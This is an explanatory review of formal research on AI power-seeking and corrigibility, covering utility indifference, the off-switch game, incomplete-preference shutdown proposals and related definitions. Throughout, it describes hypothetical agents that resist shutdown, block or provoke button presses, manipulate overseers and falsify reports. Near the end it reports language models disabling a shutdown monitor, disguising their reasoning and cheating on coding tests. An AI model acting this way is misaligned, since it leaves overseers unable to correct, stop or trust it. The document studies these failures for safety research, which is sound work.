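The wider theorem is further from the informal concept of *seeking* power. An agent that picks one of the three endings at random survives two times out of three. Turner and Tadepalli count this agent as retargetable, so by their paper's title it tends to seek power, even though an agent that chooses at random isn't seeking anything. Optimal agents at least pursue a goal, whereas in this broader sense an agent seeks power if it usually ends up where it has more options.

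Turner has also changed his mind about the earlier approach, and now thinks optimal policies are a misleading way to think about AI alignment. One reason, given in a footnote to the 2022 paper, is that rewards change a neural network during training but don't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward. If it doesn't, a theorem about what maximizes reward may be of little use for predicting what the network will do. Turner still likes the theorems, but he thinks the later paper has a better chance of applying to real systems. Thorstad's objection about rearranged values still applies to that paper, though, because it counts settings without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one.

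### Power to and power over

Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent can be well placed to achieve its goals without having power over humanity. An agent that gains POWER may be putting itself in the best position to help people, save whales or drink green tea. Gallow similarly sees no reason to think that humanity must be worse off when an AI gains power, defined relative to the AI's own ends.

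A small example with a robot and a person separates the two. The person can move freely between two rooms, and her reward depends only on which room she is in, so her POWER is 2/3. If someone locks her in one room for good, it falls to 1/2. We can measure the robot's power over her by the difference its choices can make to her POWER. All the rewards are random, as before, and the robot can control one of the following:

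| What the robot controls | Robot's POWER | Person's POWER | Robot's power over her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp that is on or off | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A lamp that is off, white or red | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| The lock on her door | 2/3 | 2/3 or 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Two rooms of its own, and the option of taking one of hers | 3/4 | 2/3 or 1/2 | 1/6 |

The simple lamp and the lock give the robot the same map, with two states it can hold for as long as it likes. POWER is therefore the same for a robot that controls the simple lamp and for a jailer. It is higher for the robot with the three-way lamp, although that lamp does nothing to the person. This ordering is wrong for a definition of power over others, and no choice of reward distribution for the robot can fix it, because the robot's map doesn't contain the information about the person.

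The last row contains the best reply to Thorstad. The robot's reward depends only on which room it is in, but for one reward function in three, the room with the highest reward is one of hers, so the robot takes it. When agents compete for the same things, more power to act can mean power over others, even for an agent with no interest in them. Turner and colleagues similarly conjectured that optimal agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they admitted that they had no formal understanding of when seeking POWER disempowers others. In the example, whether it does depends on who needs which rooms, not on the definition.

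### Measures of human power

If an AI system's own POWER doesn't show what happens to people, researchers can measure the people's power instead. Turner and colleagues mention earlier experiments that did this with empowerment. An artificial player that minimized a person's empowerment behaved like an opponent, while one that maximized it was helpful.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed making human power the objective of an AI system, and refined the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They object that empowerment counts how much people can influence without asking whether they can reach their goals. In their model a goal is a set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, they estimate the chance C(g) that the person would reach it if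 they tried, with delays lowering the score. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ of the sum of C(g)² over all possible goals

Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so two sure options give 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham square the chance of reaching each goal before adding them up, so that reliable options count for more. Suppose a person can only choose between two coin tosses, one that leads to a or b and one that leads to c or d. Each of the four outcomes has a chance of 1/2, so the sum of the squares is 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Without the squares, the sum would be 2 and the person would have 1 bit, the same as with two sure options.

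This measure avoids some of the problems with POWER. It uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so nobody gets credit for being able to pick the winning lottery ticket. A person stuck in one state also scores 0, but only if the possible goals don't overlap. If there are three states and every non-empty set of them counts as a goal, four of the seven goals include the state where the person is stuck. Those goals are already met, so the person gets log₂ 4 = 2 bits without doing anything. As with POWER, luck can count as power, depending on how someone describes the goals.

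Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. At one setting of their formula, if two people have 1 bit each and one loses it, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. An AI system that pursued this objective would have a reason not to lock the person from the example in one room, because that would reduce her power from about 1 bit to 0.

The measure still describes the power to achieve goals, not power over others. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot could empower people while gaining even more power for itself, for instance by making discoveries only it can understand. They did not study how far one person can influence what others are able to achieve. A person's score also depends on what the robot is expected to do, not on everything it could do. If the robot has the key to her door but will never use it, her score is the same as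 if there were no lock, although many people would say she is in its power.

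## Corrigibility: the informal requirements and the first formal models

A robot has less power over people who can switch it off, but most goals give it a reason to stop them from doing so. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful AI system that has no such reason. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction.

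Corrigibility was a much newer concept than validity or calculability. Logicians had judged arguments for centuries before anyone defined validity, but Soares and colleagues published their informal description of corrigibility and their first formal models of it in the same paper, so they had no long record of use against which to check a definition. The concept did have a clear purpose. Programmers will probably make mistakes when they specify an AI system's goals, and they need to be able to fix those mistakes afterwards.

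### Four informal requirements

Soares and colleagues required at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least to report the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

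Honesty is on the list because an agent can use deception to avoid correction. Suppose an agent finds out that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. If it can convince them that it already has the goal they intended, they won't try to change it, and it never has to resist. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the list's four authors worked, gives deception the same weight as resistance. It describes corrigible agents as those with "no incentives to manipulate, resist, or deceive their operators".

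Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, so an agent that would resist if it could is not corrigible, however well its programmers have restrained it. One could try to make an agent honest by subtracting points for deception, but it would then have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

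### From correction to a button

Soares and colleagues then narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button, and gave a second list:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
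5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement matters because an agent that prefers to be shut down but cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

The biggest loss in the second list is honesty, since the list rules out only lies told to stop people from pressing the button. An agent that runs a factory can falsify the accident reports and still meet all five requirements, provided nobody would press the button either way. Lying even serves the fifth requirement if it helps production. The duty to repair is gone too. If the button's battery runs down, the agent has not prevented anyone from pressing it, and nothing on the list requires the agent to mention the battery. The list also omits changes to the agent's goals and covers only shutdown, which Soares and colleagues called a brute form of correction.

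The button list is therefore too broad as a definition of corrigibility. It also adds a requirement that the agent do useful work. The informal list had no such requirement, and a brick could meet most of it.

Soares and colleagues wrote the button list to get a problem small enough to study with mathematics, not to define corrigibility, and they doubted that anyone would literally install such buttons. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does present the list as the definition of corrigibility, although he then adds truthfulness as a separate objective. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, starts from the original four requirements and explicitly sets aside deception, repair and preservation because he is concerned only with shutdown.

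### Utility indifference

In the formal model, the agent takes a first action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. The programmers have written two utility functions, one for normal work and one that rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to use the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does.

Suppose normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1. The agent can work, or it can give up 2 units of the value of normal work to obstruct the button or provoke someone into pressing it. The table gives the expected utility of each choice with shutdown worth 1, with shutdown worth 20, and with a correction explained below.

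| First action | Chance of a press | Normal value | Shutdown worth 1 | Shutdown worth 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 50% | 10 | 5.5 | 15.0 | 10 |
| Obstruct the button | 10% | 8 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 8 | 1.7 | 18.8 | 8 |

The agent obstructs the shutdown button if it values shutdown too little and provokes a press if it values shutdown too much. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise whenever the agent can take such actions at some loss of utility.

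Giving shutdown a fixed value of 10 would work in this example only while normal work is also worth 10. If the agent won a lottery and could do more with the money, it would again have a reason to protect itself from the button, so the value of shutdown has to change with the agent's prospects.

*Utility indifference*, which Soares and colleagues took from their co-author Stuart Armstrong, uses a compensating term to make the agent value both outcomes equally, whether or not somebody presses the button. Let N be the normal value the agent can expect after its first action if nobody presses the button, and let S be the shutdown value it can expect if somebody does. The agent receives an extra N − S whenever somebody presses the button. If N = 10 and S = 1, the compensation is 9, and both outcomes are worth 10.

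If p is the chance of a press, the expected utility of the first action is

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S) = N

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the chance of a press, so the agent will not give up any utility to change that chance. If it obstructs the button, N falls to 8 and the compensation falls to 7, so it gets 8 whether or not the button is pressed, which is less than it gets by working. After the button is pressed, the agent still prefers shutting down to carrying on, because the compensation is the same whatever it does next.

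Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes the same idea for changes of goal. His agent pursues one goal before the change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about.

### Where indifference fails

The agent pursues its normal goal until someone presses the button, then shuts down. But Soares and colleagues found that it fails the requirement about new agents. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly more effort, so normal work is worth 9.9 instead of 10. Software that ignores them would be a disaster if someone pressed the button, so its shutdown value is −1,000.

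| Software | N | S | Compensation | Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores shutdown, however bad the disaster and however small the saving, because the compensation fully makes up for the disaster.

The agent is indifferent to how likely a press is, but it still fails the requirements not to prevent or cause one, because it can gain by changing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. In Soares and colleagues' example, someone tosses a coin, and the normal goal is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent does nothing, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so N is 10, and the compensation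 makes a press worth 10 too. The agent's expected value is then 10, so it builds the arm. If someone else had installed an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

An arm and a coin are harmless, but an agent that cannot reach the shutdown button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad news so that people press the button. The agent behaves as if nobody will ever press it, and therefore as if pressing it after bad news could prevent the bad news.

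Soares and colleagues thought they might fix this second failure by making the compensation depend on what would have happened without the press. In the coin example, tails would have been worth 0 without a press, so a press after tails would also be worth 0 and the arm would gain nothing. They were less hopeful about the failure with new agents, because the compensation itself causes it.

The model also assumes that the programmers can write a utility function for "shutdown", but the word is hard to define. An agent in the middle of constructing a building might endanger people by stopping its cranes at once. If it should first make the site safe, it might have to keep running for days.

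### What the failures taught

Writing a formula for "make the agent indifferent to the button" let Soares and colleagues work out what an indifferent agent would do. They could see from the informal concept of corrigibility that this behaviour was wrong, even though the phrase had sounded like a good description of what programmers wanted. Taylor (2016) cites their paper as an example of how simple formal objectives often turn out, on inspection, to reward behaviour nobody intended, which is much better to learn from a proof than from a working system.

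The coin example shows only that the formula fits the concept badly, and a better formula might avoid the problem. The machinery example also shows a problem with the requirements themselves. If the agent must act exactly as it would without a button until someone presses it, it cannot use any resources to make its machines respond to the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that the requirement to pass on shutdown behaviour conflicts with the requirement to pursue the normal goal "otherwise". Someone has to decide how much effort the agent should put into preserving the button. Without a limit, the agent might use up huge resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. The failed formal definition exposed this choice, which the informal description had hidden.

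The proofs cover only agents that maximize expected utility with the two utility functions combined in this way, so they don't show that corrigibility is impossible. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require giving up utility maximization altogether.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that people usually switch a machine off because it is doing something wrong, so a machine designed to help them should treat the attempt as evidence about its own behavior. An indifferent agent ignores this evidence and treats a person pressing the button much as it would treat lightning striking its power supply.

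In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's utility.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

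- If Rob books at once, the expected value is the midpoint, 10.
- If Rob switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average value is then 30. Otherwise the value is 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

So Rob asks. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once, which is the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average harm of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this position never does worse by asking first, and does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

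This result restores a motive to repair the off switch, which the button list left out. The switch is worth 8 to Rob, so if it were broken, Rob would spend up to 8 on repairing it, whereas an indifferent agent would spend nothing.

The advantage of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the possible values run from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob is sure that Alice wants the hotel, he gains nothing by asking.

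### What the result assumes

Alice has to know what is good for her and answer accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Neth calculates how much error the confident Rob can tolerate. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. The less certain Rob can tolerate much more error, since asking is worth 18 − 26e to it and remains the better choice until e reaches about 31%.

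*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It describes the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is worse at choosing which action to propose.

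Rob must also already be trying to maximize Alice's utility. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that getting an AI system to do this is a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues did not assume it, since the normal goal in their model could be any goal, including a badly mistaken one.

Finally, Alice's answer must reveal the booking's value without changing it. Armstrong gives an example of an agent whose values depend on what people tell it. The agent is equally divided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It expects that if it asks, someone will tell it that cakes are what matter. It would then bake a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. This cannot happen in the off-switch game, because a robot that knew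 the answer in advance would already believe it.

Neth adds that the robot must maximize expected utility and be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, for example, may prefer not to ask because the answer might mislead it. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer, because strong assumptions may not hold for real systems and weak ones don't support much of a proof.

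### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose Rob could disable the off switch and then read Alice's old travel diaries, which reveal exactly how much she would value the hotel. Rob would book only if that value was positive, so its expected value would be 18, the same as from asking Alice. If Alice gives the wrong answer even 1% of the time, asking is worth only 17.74, and Rob prefers to disable the switch.

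The online article *updated deference* calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An AI system that defers only because people know something it doesn't has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from them. If it foresees this, it may resist shutdown before then, so that it is still running when it finishes learning.

This would be harmless if the system always reached the right answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines a system whose designers have mistakenly left it convinced that people want the universe filled with paperclips, and unsure only about the colour. It asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them.

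Russell replied there that a system could be so sure of something so wrong only if its designers had given every better possibility a probability of zero. He added that if the system ended up with a goal only slightly different from people's real one, people would still be far better off than without its help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, answered that the system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it isn't certain. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead it far from human values.

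They disagree about how likely a bad outcome is, but we can judge whether the game captures corrigibility without settling that. Corrigibility was originally meant to let programmers fix their mistakes, and mistakes in how a system learns what people want are among the most important. Suppose a bug makes Rob rule out that Alice dislikes the hotel, so it considers only values from 0 to 100. Rob expects 50 from booking at once and 49.5 from asking, if Alice answers wrongly 1% of the time. It therefore books without asking, and if she objects, it concludes that she has made a mistake. Alice most needs the off switch in this situation, but the game gives Rob no reason not to disable it.

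Before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the game, Soares and colleagues had already rejected uncertainty as a solution for this reason. They described an agent whose programmers mistakenly tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The agent is willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because it is not uncertain about whether the programmers gave it the right goal.

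The informal concept is about correction by an agent's programmers, so the toddler in the car does not count against it. But programmers make mistakes too, and a corrigible agent is supposed to accept their corrections even when it thinks they are wrong, whereas the robot in the game overrides them if it is confident enough. Deference that disappears once the robot is certain is therefore not what Soares and colleagues meant by corrigibility, although it may be what one wants from a system that has learned people's preferences correctly.

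Thorstad is more optimistic about the evidence that a shutdown request provides, at least when the stakes are high. A robot that expects to do good worth 40 should stop if an urgent request persuades it that there is a 1% chance of doing harm worth 10,000 instead, because the expected value of continuing is then 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −60.4. This works even if the robot isn't very uncertain, as long as it cares about the harm and believes that the people making the request might be right about it.

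## Later definitions of corrigibility and what each leaves out

Neither of the first two formal models matched the informal concept. An indifferent agent builds machines that ignore the shutdown button, and the robot in the off-switch game stops deferring once it is confident enough. Later definitions start from other features of the concept, such as what people can change about the agent, how much they know about it, and what it prefers.

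### Accepting a new policy

In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), Alexander Turner, writing online as TurnTrout, informally described corrigibility as an agent's willingness to let people change its policy without an incentive to manipulate them. His formal definition used a small map with three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, moves for ten steps, and gets a reward that depends on where it ends up. At the first step, people try to give it a new policy that leads to A. It can let them, or disable the correction and move freely.

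The agent is *weakly corrigible* to the new policy if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the correction alone, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do.

Suppose the agent values A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3. It disables the correction that would send it to A and goes to C. It would be weakly corrigible only if it valued A at least as much as B and C, so people could only send it somewhere it already wanted to go. Even then it would not be strictly corrigible, because it would do equally well by disabling the correction and walking to A by itself. To be weakly corrigible to every possible correction, it would have to value all three places equally, which would leave it with no goal.

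Designers could instead make every place worth more to the agent after a correction. It would then accept any correction, but if people were happy with it and left it alone, it would have a reason to manipulate them into correcting it.

VNM in the title stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A reward for final states gives the agent one fixed ranking of those states, but an agent that accepts whatever correction people choose, and never seeks one, would need a ranking that changes with the situation. Turner concluded that this kind of corrigibility can conflict with expected-utility maximization.

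### Final states and whole histories

One reader replied in the comments that the proof works only if the utility function depends solely on the final state. A utility function can also depend on the whole history, including the agent's actions. Suppose a history is worth 0 if the agent disables the correction, and otherwise is worth the value of its final state. Disabling the correction and going to C is now worth 0, while accepting a correction to A is worth 1. If nobody corrects the agent, it goes to C, which is worth 3, and has no reason to seek a correction. Turner agreed that a rule like this mostly solves the problem, but he thought it "seems hacky" because it just picks out the bad action and forbids it.

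Both sides are right, because they make different assumptions about what an agent can have preferences about. But if an agent can have preferences about whole histories, almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that only spins in circles maximizes a function that gives 1 to histories in which it spins and 0 to all others. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that a corrigible agent can maximize utility over histories. We would learn more from finding a utility function that produces corrigible behaviour without listing forbidden actions.

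The agent with the history rule is strictly corrigible by Turner's definition, but it manipulates people. If they are about to send it to A and it can talk them into choosing C, it gets 3 instead of 1 without disabling anything. Turner's informal description ruled this out, but his formal definition covers only disabling corrections.

Turner also proposed measuring corrigibility in bits, by how much a person's choices can determine the agent's later policy. If she can reliably install any of four policies, the agent scores 2 bits. He noted that an agent could score well on this measure even if it killed her just before adopting the policy she had chosen. It could also score well by always adopting the opposite of what she asked for, since her choices would still determine its policy.

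### People who know when to ask

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, concentrated on whether people are in a position to ask for the right thing. Their example is a chatbot that a company has trained to keep users talking. Suppose that half the users benefit from a conversation, which is worth 1 to them, that it is worth −1 to the other half, and that stopping is worth 0. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

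- Obedience: if the person asks for shutdown, the agent and any other agents it has created are certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what the person knows, stopping would be better than continuing.
- Caution: shutting down would have an expected value of at least 0 for the person.

The expected value of such an agent is provably at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks it to stop, and it obeys. In all other cases, it either stops or does at least as well as if it had stopped. On average, it therefore does no worse than an agent that always stops, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected value of at least 0.

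Without the caution condition, an agent could be perfectly obedient and still do harm. Suppose an agent takes over the ventilators in a hospital and removes the backup system. Letting it continue is worth −10, but switching it off is worth −100, so a vigilant person will not ask it to stop.

Obedience also distinguishes two chatbots that produce the same average value. The first leaves users alone and does what they ask, so the average value is 1/2. The second manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what is good for them and then does the opposite of what they ask, so its average value is also 1/2. Carey and Everitt call the second chatbot *shutdown aligned* because it stops whenever it should, but it is not shutdown instructable. The difference matters if people's values change, because the second chatbot would always fail users who came to care only about getting what they ask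 for.

The definition also helps compare earlier proposals. Taylor's *causal indifference* (2016) adds two scores for each plan, one assuming somebody has pressed the button and one assuming nobody has, and ignores the plan's effect on the chance of a press. In the earlier heavy-machinery example, software that obeys shutdown commands scores 9.9 + 1 = 10.9, and software that ignores them scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. The agent therefore writes the obedient software, which an agent with ordinary utility indifference would not do. But it still has no reason to tell people about a fault that would make them want to press the button, so it may not ensure vigilance.

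Carey and Everitt admit that their definition allows some manipulation. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure's benefit is 100 and the manipulation's harm is 20, people are still better off letting the agent continue, so even a vigilant person would not ask it to stop. The definition also excludes some good agents. An honest and obedient agent fails to qualify if its overseer is distracted and overlooks one danger, because the definition requires vigilance, which depends on the person as well as the agent.

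The definition is also hard to use as a design. Vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the person, so a program that enforced them would need the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximize it, and that corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in specifying it.

### No preference about when to stop

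In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considered an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, press the button itself, or leave it alone. Thorstad lists the six conditions of Thornley's first theorem. Most are common assumptions about rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. Thornley also found that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button.

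This suggests building an agent with no preference between stopping now and stopping later. But an agent that is also supposed to do useful work cannot treat all such outcomes as equally good. Suppose it collects coins and considers one coin today, with shutdown tonight, exactly as good as three coins over a week. If it also considers those three coins exactly as good as two coins today, it must consider one coin today as good as two, and so it would have no reason to pick up the second coin.

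Thornley's solution uses *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a pianist will not usually choose law just because the salary goes up by ten dollars. So this person leaves the two careers unranked rather than ranking them as equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent prefers two coins today to one coin today, but has no preference between either of these and three coins over a week.

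The example below shows how this removes the reason to obstruct the button:

| Choice | Coins if it stops on day 1 | Coins if it runs for 5 days | Chance of stopping on day 1 | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 5 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Obstruct the button | 0 | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |

An agent that maximizes expected coins obstructs the shutdown button. Thornley's agent compares working with obstructing separately for each length of time it might run. Obstructing costs it a coin whether it stops on day 1 or runs for five days, so it chooses to work. Thornley proved that, given some further conditions, agents with such preferences are *neutral*, meaning that they never sacrifice anything to make one length more likely than another.

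Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards this behaviour with a reward that shrinks if the agent keeps choosing the same length. Some of their agents moved around small grids, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. Thorstad reports that these agents came close to the best possible scores for neutrality and usefulness. The neutrality score depends on the probability p of each length:

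− the sum of p × log₂ p over all possible lengths

If there are two lengths, an agent that delays shutdown half the time gets the highest score, 1. An agent that never touches the delay button scores 0, although it seems a better model of accepting shutdown. Cullen and colleagues wanted random choices because they indicate that the agent has no preference. But choosing at random when delay requires no sacrifice doesn't show that the agent will refuse to sacrifice something for delay.

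Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, an agent that always extends the game gets 100, and a neutral one averages 50.5. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because that score compares the agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognize that this is not what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will have more money if he doesn't pay his taxes, ignoring that his choice affects whether he goes to jail. The comparison is fair, but an agent that considered how its choices affect its own lifespan would have a reason to obstruct the button.

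Neutral agents can still deceive people. A commenter on the forum post *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* observed that avoiding shutdown is often a side effect of tricking people or hiding things from them. Suppose an agent produces more on every day it runs if it falsifies the accident reports. It does better by lying however long it runs, and the lies also keep people from pressing the shutdown button. The agent is still neutral because it gave up nothing to avoid shutdown. Hudson adds that an agent that considers each possible run length separately treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

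*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds incomplete preferences to assistance games, the framework from which the off-switch game comes, by attaching a shutdown instruction to each action. Non-Archimedean utilities represent values that no amount of a lesser value can outweigh. Nayebi's definition gives safety a similar priority over the agent's task.

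### Five objectives in order of importance

Nayebi combines five objectives in this order of priority: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five. Because the weights are far enough apart and the value of the task is limited, success at the task can never make up for violating one of the other objectives.

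For example, the value of the task might range from −10 to 10, with weights of 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1. The agent scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so acting at once lowers its weighted score by 200 points and can gain at most 20 on the task. It loses 120 points for a false statement. Nayebi proved that in a game with a single decision, an agent following the best policy always waits for permission, preserves access to the switch and tells the truth. He extended a version of the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

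He also proved that corrigibility and benefit are independent. An agent can wait for permission and still do harm on average, for instance because the person approves bad proposals. This doesn't count against the definition, because corrigibility was meant to let people correct an agent, and people can use that ability badly.

The formula for truthfulness leaves a more serious gap. An agent gets the maximum score if everything it tells the person is true, so an agent that tells the person nothing also gets the maximum score. Suppose an agent's task goal is badly designed and ignores bystanders, and the agent proposes to demolish a wall that it knows someone is standing behind. It can ask for permission without mentioning the bystander. The informal requirement not to deceive people surely excludes this.

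In the single-decision version, the second objective penalizes any change in the switch's expected accessibility, whether an increase or a decrease. Repairing a broken switch therefore scores −1, the same as breaking a working one. If the agent could choose what to propose, it would have a reason not to propose the repair, which is the opposite of what the informal list requires.

Nayebi also used the halting problem to prove that no program can determine, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether that agent will ever violate the requirements. Checking becomes feasible when limited to a fixed number of steps.

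### Refusal without a reward

Hudson defines corrigible *goals* instead of agents. Suppose people can send an agent updates through designated channels. Now imagine that the updates will have no effect, so the agent is sure to keep its goal. If this never changes which actions are best, the goal is corrigible, because the agent has nothing to gain by avoiding updates.

Hudson also describes how to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty. They then reward each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, and add a small bonus for accepting updates.

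In one of Hudson's examples, an agent has to reach a target and passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can first make a detour to a button that disables the requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 6 by the direct route and 4 with the detour, and that the chance of a request is 50%. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
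| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 3 | 6.1 |
| Disable requests first, refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Disable requests first, accept shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and stops if it gets a request. Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until a request arrives, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it would have without the transformation.

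This assumes that blocking updates always reduces the agent's reward. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the transformation does not strictly discourage actions that block updates without reducing it. The transformation also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken update channel. The reward for each action is calculated as if the agent will refuse updates, so a working channel adds nothing to it, while the repair takes time.

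Hudson tested this kind of corrigibility in three language models by giving them coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and warning them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, but this fell to 1.0% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%, while cheating rose slightly, from 87.0% to 92.2% of cases. Hudson intended this result, since the models kept their original goal of passing the tests and left people able to stop them. A goal can therefore be corrigible in Hudson's sense and still lead a model to cheat.

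### Shutdown in particular circumstances

Thorstad objects that good shutdown behaviour depends on the circumstances. He therefore describes the problem as designing agents that stop when asked in circumstances C, do not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. In arguments about existential risk, C covers the cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown because it might be good for an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe to encourage people to stop it.

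He also questions whether Thornley's theorem applies once somebody has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up, but prefers to drop them if Thorstad asks. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running until asked to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and it also changes the history. After such a request, an agent that respects people's wishes may object to blocking the button, which violates Thornley's condition that it does not care about tampering. Thornley and Thorstad thus disagree, like Turner and his commenter, about whether an agent can care about what it did as well as what resulted.

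Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad answers that nobody would need to train this aversion unless the agent was already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who begged it to stop. He thinks this willingness has to be argued for separately. He is right that the theorem does not establish it, although the theorem does show what happens if the training fails.

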